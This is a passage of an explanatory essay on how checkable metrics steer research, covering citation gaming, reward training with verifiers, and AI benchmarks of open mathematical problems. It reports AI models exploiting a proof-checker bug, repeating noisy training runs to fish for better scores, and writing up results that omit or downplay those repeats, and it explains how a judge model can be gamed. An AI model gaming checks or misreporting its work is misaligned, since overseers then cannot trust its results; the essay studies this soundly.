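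Another Italian study, on authorship rather than citations, gives a better idea of scale. In Italy's national assessment of research from 2004 to 2010, a university earned one point for an excellent paper and lost half a point for each paper it failed to submit. A university could avoid the penalty if productive professors let unproductive colleagues sign their papers. Abramo and colleagues looked for this among 20,512 professors in the sciences. The share with no indexed publications was 5.9% in the assessment period and 5.5% in 2012–2016, after the rules became known.

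The rule barely changed how many Italian professors published. About 680 of the professors started publishing, but nearly 600 others stopped. At some universities, an unusually large share of the papers by those who started had co-authors only from the same university, which could reflect either gift authorship or genuine help from colleagues.

### Bad methods can spread without cheating

Judging scientists by output can lower standards even when nobody responds to the incentive. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, simulated a population of laboratories that test hypotheses and publish positive results. From time to time an old lab closes, and a new one copies the methods of a lab that has published a lot, with small random changes, so methods can become careless without any lab deciding to lower its standards.

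The labs differ in how much effort they put into avoiding mistakes. In the model, a lab's false-positive rate α, the chance that it "finds" an effect that doesn't exist, is

α = W / (1 + (1 − W)·e)

where W is its chance of detecting a real effect and e is its effort. If W is 0.8, an effort of 75 gives a false-positive rate of 5%, and the minimum effort of 1 gives 67%.

Suppose one hypothesis in ten is true. Out of 1,000 hypotheses, the careful lab finds 80 of the 100 real effects and reports 45 false ones, so 36% of its positive results are wrong. The careless lab finds the same 80 and reports 600 false ones, so 88% are wrong. But the careless lab has 680 results to publish, compared with 125 for the careful lab. It can also test more hypotheses in the same time, because each test takes less work.

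In the simulations, effort fell to its minimum as new labs copied productive ones. Having some labs repeat others' studies and penalizing results that failed to replicate slowed the decline but did not stop it. The model leaves out much that protects real science, such as readers who can recognize a careless study without repeating it. But Smaldino and McElreath also reviewed six decades of research on statistical power, called W here, in the behavioral sciences and found that it had not improved, even though methodologists had spent most of that time explaining why it should.

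### Novel and interdisciplinary topics

Evaluation clearly affects the form in which researchers publish. Purnell cites a study of Britain's national assessments in which journal articles rose from 57% of the work universities submitted in 2001 to 77% in 2014, while the share of books, chapters and reports fell. There is less evidence that evaluation changes what researchers study, which matters more for the streetlight effect.

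Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against novelty in science*, examined research articles from 2001 and called an article novel if its references combined journals that no earlier article had cited together. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to end up among the 1% most cited in the long run. In the first few years, however, they were less likely to be top cited, and they tended to appear in journals with lower impact factors, meaning fewer recent citations per article. A committee that relies on recent citations or the journal's reputation will therefore tend to undervalue highly novel papers.

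Lists of approved journals can have a similar effect on interdisciplinary work. *How journal rankings can suppress interdisciplinary research* (Rafols and colleagues, 2012) compared British business schools with research units that study innovation, which draw on more disciplines. The journal ranking that business schools used favored them because its top journals covered a narrower range of disciplines than its lower-ranked ones. An analysis based on citations gave a different result, and in this case the count was fairer to interdisciplinary work than the list based on reputation.

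Review by experts who read the work may not be much better than counting output. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment at a leading American university that randomly assigned evaluators to grant proposals. Highly novel proposals received lower scores. Baccini's review of the effects of research evaluation cites a study which found that Britain's national assessment, though based entirely on peer review, hindered interdisciplinary management research. Abolishing counts would therefore not by itself make evaluators welcome unusual questions.

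These studies all examine how evaluators treat novel work, except the one on management research. Penalizing novel work gives researchers a reason to avoid it, but they may not do so. Baccini also cites research finding that scientists under evaluation avoid risky topics and work on popular ones. Nobody has shown an effect on topics as Butler did for journals, using a date when the incentive changed and a comparison group it did not affect.

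### What a proof checker changes

A citation shows only that someone, possibly the paper's own author, mentioned the paper. Publication shows only that a few reviewers approved it. Neither establishes that the result is correct, so researchers who trade citations and labs that do careless work can do well on both measures.

A proof assistant such as Lean establishes that a proof is correct, and personal connections and reputation don't affect the result. In the model of competing labs, the false-positive rate would be close to zero even for labs that made little effort. Misformalized statements and software bugs leave some room for cheating, but an expert who finds one can usually demonstrate it beyond dispute, whereas it is much harder to prove that a scientist cited a friend for the wrong reason. The part of Campbell's law about corruption of the indicator should therefore apply far less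 to formal proofs than to citations.

The employment office is the better comparison, because its staff distorted their work without recording any false placements. Mathematicians can likewise distort theirs by choosing easy theorems. Suppose groups working on easy theorems prove six a year, groups working on hard ones prove two, and each group trains successors in proportion to its output. If 10% of groups start on easy theorems, their share rises to 25% after one generation, 50% after two, 75% after three and 90% after four. This happens even though every theorem is correct and nobody has changed their mind about what is worth proving.

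That calculation assumes that employers count theorems. A department that reads them, or asks experts about them, can still prefer the group that proves two. The pressure in Australia came from the price the government put on each paper. A verifier attaches no money to the results it accepts, so how strongly it pulls research depends on what universities and funders do with those results. They may well be tempted to count them, because anyone can confirm an accepted proof at almost no cost, whereas Central Queensland University spent more on verifying its publications than it earned from them.

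A count of accepted proofs would also have the main defect of the Australian formula, which paid the same for every refereed article. The kernel accepts both routine lemmas and major theorems, and an author can split one long proof into dozens of lemmas. Even a weak paper takes some work to write, but an AI system can produce correct, pointless lemmas for the price of the computing time. Norway avoided counting all articles equally by giving more points for those in leading journals, which people had to select. Giving more credit for important theorems would likewise require people to judge which theorems are important.

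## How training on automatic rewards makes AI strongest at checkable work

One common way of training AI models rewards a model when an automatic verifier accepts its output. If this makes AI most useful on checkable questions, researchers who want its help have a reason to choose those questions, even if universities and funders choose not to reward them for it.

### How the training works

The method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A language model writes by picking each next word at random from a set of probabilities, which depend on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In a common version of the method, training on one problem takes four steps:

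1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, which differ because of the random choices.
2. The verifier gives each answer a score of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. The program adjusts the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

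Suppose 2 of 8 answers pass. The average score is 0.25, so each pass has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and each failure has an advantage of 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. In general, an answer i with score rᵢ has the advantage Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄, where r̄ is the group's average score. The program adjusts the model's weights to increase the sum of Aᵢ·log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the model's probability of writing answer i. It then moves on to other problems.

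Every answer that passes the check gets +0.75, whether it is a sound argument, a lucky guess, or an exploit of a bug in the checker. Three of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's supposed proofs relied on such a bug in older versions of Lean.

If every answer in a group fails, or every answer passes, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group. With eight attempts per group, a model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail every attempt in 92% of groups (0.99⁸). At a success rate of 10%, this happens in 43% of groups, and at 50%, in fewer than 1%. So the method needs problems that the model can already solve sometimes.

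Without a verifier, the method has no scores to compare, so the model can't learn from its answers. Experts could supply the scores, but at half an hour per answer, scoring eight answers to each of 1,000 questions would take 4,000 hours, or about two years of one person's work, for a single round of training.

### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei turned this observation into a general rule. Verifier's law holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to train on. The table applies them to a formal proof, a new method of training AI models and an essay on what caused a war.

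| Condition | Formal proof | New training method | Essay on a war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good answer is | Yes | Mostly | No |
| A check takes seconds | Often | No | No |
| Many checks can run at once | Yes | Only with a lot of hardware | No |
| The score closely tracks quality | Yes, if the formal statement is right | Results vary from run to run | Experts disagree |
| The score ranks answers from worse to better | No, it only accepts or rejects | Yes | Roughly |

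The law is a conjecture, and Wei's evidence for it is itself subject to the streetlight effect. Wei points out that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past decade meet the first four conditions. But Wei also says that a benchmark that didn't meet those conditions would be unlikely to become popular. If AI had made equally fast progress on tasks that are hard to verify, popular benchmarks would not have shown it.

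Discoveries outside benchmarks offer a rough test. METR's *Q* (2026), an August note on how far AI has sped up discovery, found that the rate of public reports had risen sharply for software vulnerabilities and somewhat for mathematical results. It found no dramatic acceleration in optimizations, such as faster algorithms. Verifier's law implies that these should have accelerated too, because a program can time an algorithm and rank it against others. METR notes that AI companies may be keeping their best optimizations to themselves. Earlier researchers may also have left less room for improvement in optimization than in the search for vulnerabilities.

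How easily a task can be checked also depends on the work people do beforehand. Wei's examples are a competition problem, which anyone can mark instantly with an answer key, and code, which is tedious to read but quick to run against good tests. This suggests a loop in which models improve where checks exist, researchers use them there, and the results give people a reason to build more checks in the same places. Questions that started without a verifier would fall further behind, even if they lacked one only by accident.

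Some evidence supports parts of this loop. Ding and colleagues report that the clearest audited successes of research agents come from pairing a language model with an automatic verifier. In FunSearch, for example, a model proposes programs and an evaluator runs them, which has led to new mathematical results. Checks on other aspects of research are less common. Of the 24 systems in their sample, 83% released their code, but only 38% reported any way of verifying that a result was new.

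### Passing tests and passing review

Software is a good place to measure how far AI's checkable skills exceed its other skills, because tests and people can judge the same piece of work. *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, distinguishes fast feedback, such as tests, from slower feedback, such as reviewers' requests, which also cover taste and policy. Most strict pass-or-fail checks provide the fast kind.

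METR's *Research Update* (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model from Anthropic, 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers an average of 1.3 hours each. The model's code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, with a wide margin of error. METR's staff then read 15 of the submissions and judged that none was ready to be added to the project.

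People often quote that zero out of 15, but 11 of the 15 had also failed the tests, so the tests and reviewers disagreed only about the other four. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its core function that the developers' tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, about a third of the time the whole task had taken. The code that passed had nearly as many documentation and formatting problems as the code that failed, so passing the tests was little indication of quality in those areas.

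METR's larger study from 2026, in which maintainers rejected about half the AI-written changes that had passed the tests, also measured how strict the maintainers were. METR mixed in human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, without telling the maintainers who had written each change. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these human-written changes. METR therefore divided the AI acceptance rates by 0.68, so a rate of 34% became 50%. The models' corrected acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points below their score on the tests.

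There is much less evidence that the gap is growing. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance rates, but the difference was only marginally significant. When METR kept only models that were the best when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The step from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved code quality, which reviewers notice but tests mostly don't measure.

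METR suspected in 2025 that training on automatic rewards might contribute to the gap. Neither study can show this, because neither compares models trained with and without such rewards. Explaining a project's standards to the model might also close much of the gap, and METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems it found in 2026.

### Open-ended research

Tests miss part of what makes code good, and far more of what makes research good. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who had written the papers then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either research question.

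Verifier's law predicts this contrast, since a program either runs or crashes, while an expert has to judge the answer to an open question. But there were only two papers, and their authors might have undervalued an approach unlike their own. The research questions may also have been harder than the engineering, in which case an agent could have failed at them even if a program could check the answers.

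A second experiment, by the research group Epoch AI, helps separate the two explanations. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a task that did have a numerical score for success. The agents had to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Their results were compared with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Two models that had not seen the paper on that method, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips and no internet access.

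Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, and 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. It seems to have copied earlier techniques. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. A numerical score was therefore not enough, though this one fell well short of Wei's conditions because each check required a training run. If a run took 100 hours of computing, an agent could do only 30 runs, whereas a system that searches for proofs can try thousands.

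The score was also noisy, and both models exploited this by repeating nearly identical training runs, which gave useless changes more chances to look good. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). If a method has no effect and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average make the method look 1.5 points better than it is. Sol's write-up left out the repeats, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. Epoch's researchers had to check every result themselves, so using the agents saved less expert time than it seemed to.

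Newer models, whose training data probably included the paper, did better but still fell short of its result. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the human method from memory. Carrying out a known idea was therefore still difficult, so the missing 85% doesn't reflect only a lack of originality.

Later models also still fall short in less specialized work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

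### Progress where no program can check

Models are nevertheless getting better at work that is hard to score. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report progress on both hard-to-score and checkable tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update from November. For the checkable tasks, they measure a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. This horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months, and it now reaches up to 27 hours on new, harder checkable tasks.

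In the same update, described in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These findings are compatible with steady improvement, since models' designs can get better each year before any is good enough for METR to use.

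Models could improve at such tasks by applying skills they learn on checkable problems, much as a programmer who learns to plan and catch mistakes may also write better reports. They could also improve through a different kind of reward, in which another model replaces the verifier.

One way to build such a reward is with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular question. For an essay on the causes of a war, historians might give three points for discussing the main rival explanation, two for using documents from the time, and five for an argument that fits the order of events. A second model, the judge, checks each essay against the criteria. The total, divided by ten, replaces the verifier's 0 or 1. If four essays score 0.8, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, the average is 0.6, and their advantages are +0.2, +0.2, −0.1 and −0.3. The rest of the training works as before. A simpler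 judge gives each answer an overall mark without a rubric.

The judge does not need to be very accurate. If it accepts 80% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, a good answer's average reward is 0.5 higher than a bad one's, compared with 1 higher under a perfect verifier. The model learns more slowly but still improves. Training goes wrong if some type of bad answer passes 95% of the time, perhaps because it is long, confident and full of the rubric's key terms. That type then gets a higher average reward than a good answer, so training will favor it as soon as the model happens to produce it. In the essay example, the third essay's score could rise from 0.5 to 0.8 if it added a paragraph that named the rival explanation without weighing it and the judge wrongly counted that as discussion. Its advantage would change from −0.1 to about +0.13.

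Models already write in ways that could exploit such a judge. In Epoch's experiment, both write-ups described the methods in great detail, although the methods did little, and both barely acknowledged earlier work. A judge that read only the write-ups might well have rewarded them. Users also can't assume that a model will detect flaws in another model's work or its own. Ding and colleagues cite a finding by the developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it evaluated itself. GPT-4 is old, but the recent result on philosophical arguments suggests the same weakness in a field with no strict verifier.

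An outside measurement can correct a judge. In Eureka, another system that Ding and colleagues describe, a language model writes the code that computes the reward, but the system keeps that code only if training with it measurably improves performance. This kind of correction isn't possible for the historians' essay, which has no result to measure, so the rubric and the judge have to be right from the start.

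METR noted in 2025 that if model judges can give useful rewards on a large scale, the gap between tests and human review is less likely to be a fundamental barrier. Such judges would also weaken the loop between verifiers and AI progress, because AI effort could go to questions that are not strictly checkable. But research might then be pulled toward whatever judges can score consistently, which includes more than verifiers can check but is still not the same as what is important.

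### Which kinds of mathematics AI does best

Mathematics can help test whether checkability explains where AI succeeds, because a proof assistant can in principle check proofs in any branch. Yet Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, told Physics World that AI seems to do much better at some types of mathematics than others.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) wrote *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* in August, days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. He noticed that nearly all of the most famous results by large language models (LLMs) were examples or counterexamples. They included the first non-sofic group, which group theorists had long sought, and a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when functions built from polynomials can be reversed.

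Easy checking seems the obvious explanation for AI's strength at checkable work. In *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) points out that the Jacobian counterexample was quick to check once the AI had found it among a large number of possibilities. Factoring a large number has the same generator-verifier gap, since the factors are hard to find but easy to check.

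Other examples are much harder to check. In 1981 the mathematician Gluskin showed that in every dimension n there are two normed spaces, meaning spaces with a notion of length, that differ by at least a fixed multiple of n. Gowers regards this as an example rather than a theorem in the usual sense. But Gluskin chose the spaces at random and had to prove that such a choice would probably work, so nobody could confirm the result by a quick calculation. One of OpenAI's ten results, on how fast certain Ramsey numbers grow, also covers infinitely many cases and needs a proof. And Lean's kernel checks a written proof in the same way whether it concerns a counterexample or a general theorem. So the ease of checking the final result can't explain the whole pattern.

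Gowers has a different explanation, which is that LLMs know a great deal of mathematics and work fast enough to make many failed attempts. This helps with problems that can be solved by a long series of fairly ordinary ideas, as many searches for examples can. Some support comes from experts, who often found on closer inspection that a surprising solution was less novel than it had first seemed. Gowers suggests that people do better when they must judge early on which ideas are worth pursuing. If each step of a proof offers ten options, a search through a billion paths gets only nine steps deep. Someone who can rule out eight of the ten options at every step gets about 30 steps deep by searching the same number of paths.

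Checkability may still matter before a proof is finished. A verifier can confirm a finished proof but not the promise of a half-finished idea. Gowers found that ChatGPT often claimed to have reduced a problem to a narrower question, which sounded like progress until it had happened five times and led nowhere. Training that rewards only the finished proof treats a direct route the same as one with a thousand dead ends, so it does little to teach models which routes to avoid. Gowers proposes penalizing dead ends during training to see whether models then solve different kinds of problems.

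He expected his observations to become outdated quickly, and the pattern already has a large exception. Schneier mentions that Anthropic published an attempt by its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and a proof made with AI appeared in November 2026. The hypothesis says that every number in an infinite set lies on a particular line, so proving it means proving a general theorem rather than finding an example.

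Gowers also suggests giving a carefully designed set of problems to weaker models with limited access to the mathematical literature, then looking at what the solved problems have in common. The set could test the effect of checkability directly if it paired problems that mathematicians find equally hard, with a quick automatic check for only one problem in each pair. If the models did no better on the problems with a check, wide knowledge and fast search would be the better explanation.

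## How lists of open problems are filtered for what a program can check

A set of problems like the one Gowers suggests also needs a person or a program to mark the answers. Most tests of AI in mathematics use problems that people have already solved, so a program can compare each answer with the known one. Open problems have no known answers, but they make attractive tests because a model can't have memorized the solution and a correct answer is new mathematics.

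Experts can grade such answers, but slowly. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a June meeting where 30 mathematicians spent two days grading 39 AI solutions, about a day and a half of expert time per solution. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026), a benchmark that a program grades, tested three models over 1,476 attempts in total. If each attempt had produced a written proof, grading them all at the same rate would have taken one mathematician about ten years.

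When a program marks solutions, people don't have to, but the designers of a list can then include only problems that a program can mark. How much of mathematics this excludes depends on whether a solution has to be a mathematical object or a formal proof.

### Lists that ask for an object

*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) presents HorizonMath, a set of 113 problems, all but ten of them unsolved. Every answer must be a definite object, such as a number, a polynomial or a graph, not a written proof.

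One problem asks for three Latin squares of order 10, which are 10 × 10 grids with each digit from 0 to 9 once in every row and column. Any two of the squares must be orthogonal, meaning that laying one on top of the other produces all 100 ordered pairs of digits. Nobody knows whether three such squares exist. If a model proposes three, a program can check them by looking at just 300 pairs of digits. But a model that proved no such squares exist would get no credit.

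Most of the problems ask for an exact formula for a number, such as 1.77425..., that mathematicians know only as a decimal. The program accepts a formula that agrees with the number to 20 decimal places, or to as many as are known. Agreement is strong evidence that the formula is correct, but not proof. A model can match the decimals without finding a formula, for instance by computing an integral numerically, so a language model screens the answers for forbidden methods. The screening model rejected 50 answers from one version of GPT-5.6 Sol that had passed the numerical check. The best-scoring version solved 13 problems, six of them previously open.

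Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* announced a similar benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, with 14 problems, and the list had grown to 50 by the end of July 2026. Mathematicians propose the problems and an editorial board judges whether they are interesting enough, but a problem is eligible only if a program can check its solution. Epoch would ideally have sampled at random from all unsolved problems. In *About FrontierMath*, it acknowledges that its rule excludes many important questions and tilts the list toward combinatorics and number theory.

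The mathematician Dan Romik, who sits on the editorial board, gives the Riemann hypothesis as an example in commentary for Epoch AI. A disproof would fit the format because it would be a number that a program could test, but a proof would not fit.

Adamczewski thinks the same is true of most open problems, which have no generator-verifier gap of this kind because they call for a proof of a general statement. Even eligible problems can have faulty verifiers. Of the four sample problems in Epoch AI's original announcement, the one in the highest tier of importance was to find an algorithm that decides whether a knot has unknotting number one, meaning that the knot can be undone by letting the string pass through itself once. In July, Epoch removed that problem and one other because their verifiers would not identify correct solutions reliably enough.

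Epoch also estimates that 10% to 40% of its 50 problems, or 5 to 20, have no solution in the required form. A system that solved every solvable problem on the list could therefore score as low as 60%. Epoch dropped one problem because the smallest counterexample might be too large for the verifier to handle.

### Lists that ask for a Lean proof

OEIS Open avoids most of these difficulties by asking for a proof in Lean. A conjecture is eligible if someone can state it in Lean, whatever form its solution takes. Lean's kernel checks every proof, so nobody has to write a separate verifier for each problem. A false conjecture is still a fair task, because the model can disprove it. The only impossible tasks are conjectures that can be neither proved nor disproved from Lean's axioms.

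The conjectures come from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public database of sequences such as the prime numbers. Most of the filtering happened earlier, when Tsoukalas and colleagues collected the conjectures to test AlphaProof Nexus, an AI system that searches for proofs.

| Stage | Conjectures | Basis for selection |
|---|---|---|
| Original collection | 2,649 | Open conjectures in the OEIS |
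| Gemini's choice | 500 | Non-trivial, interesting, not famous, and suited to automated proof |
| Final benchmark | 492 | Eight dropped for technical reasons |
| Solved by Claude Opus 4.8 | 147 | Proof or disproof accepted, at up to $50 an attempt |

Gemini, Google's language model, was instructed to look for "good candidates for automated theorem-proving" and rejected 81% of the conjectures in one step. Checkability had also influenced the choice of integer sequences as the subject. Conjectures about them mostly involve whole numbers and simple operations, so they are less likely to be formalized incorrectly than conjectures about more complicated objects.

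The headline result is that Claude solved 30% of the final 492 conjectures. It could solve at least 5.5% of the original 2,649, and possibly more, since Adamczewski did not run the models on the conjectures Gemini had rejected. It's hard to tell whether the filter raised or lowered the score, because Gemini was supposed to leave out both trivial conjectures, which would have been easy, and famous ones, which would probably have been hard.

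The count of 147 is also slightly uncertain. A second proof checker gave a total of 144. It rejected solutions to five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect, and accepted solutions to two others that the first checker had run out of resources to confirm. Adamczewski did not review the Lean statements and expects some to be misformalized, which would probably make them easier to solve.

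It is less clear how much the conjectures matter. One mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed about 180 of them, or 37%. For 47%, the sequence's OEIS entry lists no links or references. Neither figure proves that a conjecture is unimportant, and volunteer editors keep contrived sequences out of the database. But Adamczewski concludes that most of the conjectures have probably received little attention.

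One of the more expensive solutions proved a 2025 conjecture about remainders. It cost $86, in a run that allowed $200 per attempt. The conjecture was that when 1², 2², ..., n² are each divided by n, the remainders add up to at most (n² − 1)/2, rounded down. For n = 5, the remainders are 1, 4, 4, 1 and 0, which add up to 10, and the limit is 12. The proof used fairly advanced number theory, but probably few people were interested in the result.

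A list for Lean can instead start from problems chosen for their interest and difficulty. Bloom, who runs a website that collects the questions of the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 65 of its 652 open problems this way. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) used the same kind of check on these problems, which became 68 conjectures in Lean. Fifty already had Lean statements in the Formal Conjectures collection, and Adamczewski and Bloom formalized the other 18 themselves instead of leaving them out. Tsoukalas and colleagues, by contrast, had tried the 353 statements of Erdős problems that volunteers had already formalized.

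Claude Fable 5 solved 44% of a random sample of 100 conjectures from OEIS Open at up to $200 an attempt, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 43%. Neither solved any of the 68 Erdős conjectures at up to $300. The agents had extra tools for the Erdős problems, but those tools had made no difference on OEIS Open, so the gap comes almost entirely from the choice of problems, and a score on one checkable list is a poor guide to the score on another.

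A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, solved two of the 68 under the same limit. In further attempts, which brought the total cost to over $220,000, it solved three more, including a question about sets of whole numbers that Erdős first asked in 1931. Designers who need a verifier can therefore still include important problems, though minor ones are easier to collect in large numbers and give models more chances to score.

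A Lean benchmark still can't cover some mathematics. Mathlib must contain the definitions that a conjecture needs, or they must be short enough to add. A model may also find a correct argument and fail to formalize it, which is one reason Epoch chose object-checking for its earlier list. Each problem must also be a statement that a model can prove or disprove. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem asks for the fewest colors needed to color the plane so that no two points a distance of 1 apart have the same color. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, so Adamczewski and Bloom had to replace the question with three conjectures, one for each possible answer.

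That rewording did no harm, but other results cannot be expressed in the benchmark's format. If a model showed that a conjecture would imply the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem, mathematicians might regard this as the best available answer for now, but the benchmark would record a failure.

### Lists that experts grade

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, doesn't use a program to check answers. Its second batch had ten problems from the contributors' own research, in fields as different as computability theory, metric geometry and von Neumann algebras. The contributors had already solved the problems but not published the solutions, so every problem was solvable and no model could look up the answer.

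Human grading also filters the problems. Abouzaid and colleagues accepted only problems with a known proof of at most eight pages, partly to keep the work manageable for referees. They also tried the candidates on several AI models beforehand and dropped two because a model had found a short route to the answer in earlier papers. The models had failed on all ten that remained. The list was therefore fairly hard for the AI of the time but left out any problem whose only known proof was long.

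For seven of the ten problems, at least one of four AI systems still produced an acceptable solution. In October, First Proof (2026) reported results for a third batch of ten problems, with proofs of up to 12 pages. The best system solved nine, and another solved the tenth. Nobody had chosen these problems for what a program could check, so that kind of selection does not explain AI's success in mathematics. AI might still be weaker on problems that need a long proof or a new theory.

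Referees also noticed problems that Lean doesn't check for. Several solutions to one second-batch problem took wording and even labels from an earlier paper by the problem's author without citing it. In the third batch, only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations. However, some of the written solutions covered the routine steps in great detail and rushed through the hardest one, a flaw that Lean would catch because it checks every step.

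None of the three designs tests whether AI can ask a good question. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding conjectures, definitions and frameworks at least as important as proving theorems, but they have no concrete proposal for measuring AI's ability to find them. Hiring more referees would not solve this problem, because they would need to know which of today's definitions will turn out to be useful.

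### OpenAI's 4,000 problems

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that they fall into 372 groups and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. The model therefore made progress on about 9% of the 4,000 problems and fully solved about 6%.

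Most earlier announcements of AI mathematics reported only the successes. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that such reports omit how many problems the AI failed to solve. OpenAI's figure of 4,000 partly addresses this complaint. Most of the results came from one prompt to one agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Human guidance is therefore unlikely to explain many of them.

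A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the problems were chosen. Leech and colleagues describe the 4,000 problems as major open problems, which would make them quite unlike the conjectures in OEIS Open, but this doesn't show how OpenAI chose them. It could have gathered every well-known problem it could find, or had a model pick the most promising ones, as Gemini did for OEIS Open. In the second case, the 9% success rate would overstate how well the model does on major problems in general. Leech and colleagues also mention a 45% success rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement, but OpenAI used thousands of agents at once for that result, so we can't attribute the drop to 9% to the choice of problems alone.

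The solutions are better evidence than the success rate. Only 42% of the results have complete Lean proofs, so OpenAI evidently didn't limit the release to what a program had checked. Counterexamples make up only 78 of the 372 results, or 21%, and most of the rest are general proofs. One of these proofs, at 199 pages, shows that the Riemann zeta function, the subject of the Riemann hypothesis, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. A list that accepted only objects would therefore have missed most of what the model could do. As recently as July, Romik had expected AI's breakthroughs over the following year to be fairly short and to consist largely of counterexamples and rare objects.

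Leech and colleagues also report that the results cover most broad areas of mathematics and include 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models rank as most important. This is evidence against the idea that AI can solve only obscure, easily checked problems, but the results could still be skewed toward particular fields. Suppose OpenAI had tried 1,000 problems in combinatorics and 100 in algebraic geometry, and the model had solved 10% of each. The release would contain 100 results in combinatorics and 10 in algebraic geometry, even though the model was equally good at both. To separate the company's choices from the model's strengths, we need to know how many problems OpenAI tried in each field, as well as how many the model solved.

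### Do mathematicians follow the lists?

People who build benchmarks choose problems a program can check because they have to, and they mostly say so. This selection would become drift in mathematics only if mathematicians, or the companies whose models they use, chose their own problems from these lists when other problems mattered more.

Companies pay some attention to the lists. By July, OpenAI had bought access to the verifiers for Epoch's open problems, and no other organization had. Bloom hopes the benchmark will guide AI's efforts in directions that interest mathematicians, so it is partly meant to steer research. A list of real open problems, even one that leans toward combinatorics, is probably an improvement if companies would otherwise have worked on competition problems.

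Mathematicians also have a small incentive to turn open questions into checkable tasks. In a call for problems on the website of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, Epoch offers them paid contracts for this work, and the pay usually depends on how complex the verifier is. Daniel Litt, another member of Epoch's editorial board, finds the conversion mathematically interesting and hopes colleagues will consider which of their favorite conjectures allow it. A mathematician who does so spends time on the checkable version of a question, but may already have been working on that question.

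The Erdős problems are the best evidence that a list can redirect attention. Bloom says many of the ones AI has solved were obscure, and mathematicians had forgotten them until the Erdős Problems website made them popular. Several needed only slight changes to well-known techniques. But the website includes problems because Erdős posed or liked them, whether or not a program can check the answer, so its influence comes from being a convenient list.

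Epoch's own list is less likely to revive forgotten questions. A problem qualifies only if it is at least ten years old and at least two independent teams have worked on it. By August, researchers had solved two listed problems with help from AI. Mathematicians had wanted both solved long before Epoch wrote verifiers for them. One was to construct a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. The other was to find a polynomial whose symmetries form the group M₂₃.

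## How gaps in proof libraries steer the choice of mathematics

A Hadamard matrix is easy to describe to a computer because it is only a grid of 1s and −1s. Many other mathematical objects are much harder to describe. Nobody can state a theorem in Lean until every object in it has a definition, and most definitions rest on others. Stating a theorem takes a few lines if Mathlib, Lean's main shared library, already has the definitions, but writing missing definitions can take thousands. Machine checking therefore takes much less work in some branches of mathematics than in others, for reasons that may have nothing to do with their importance.

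### Two chains of definitions

The OEIS Open conjecture about remainders limits their sum when 1², 2², ..., n² are each divided by n. In Lean, the statement can be this short:

```
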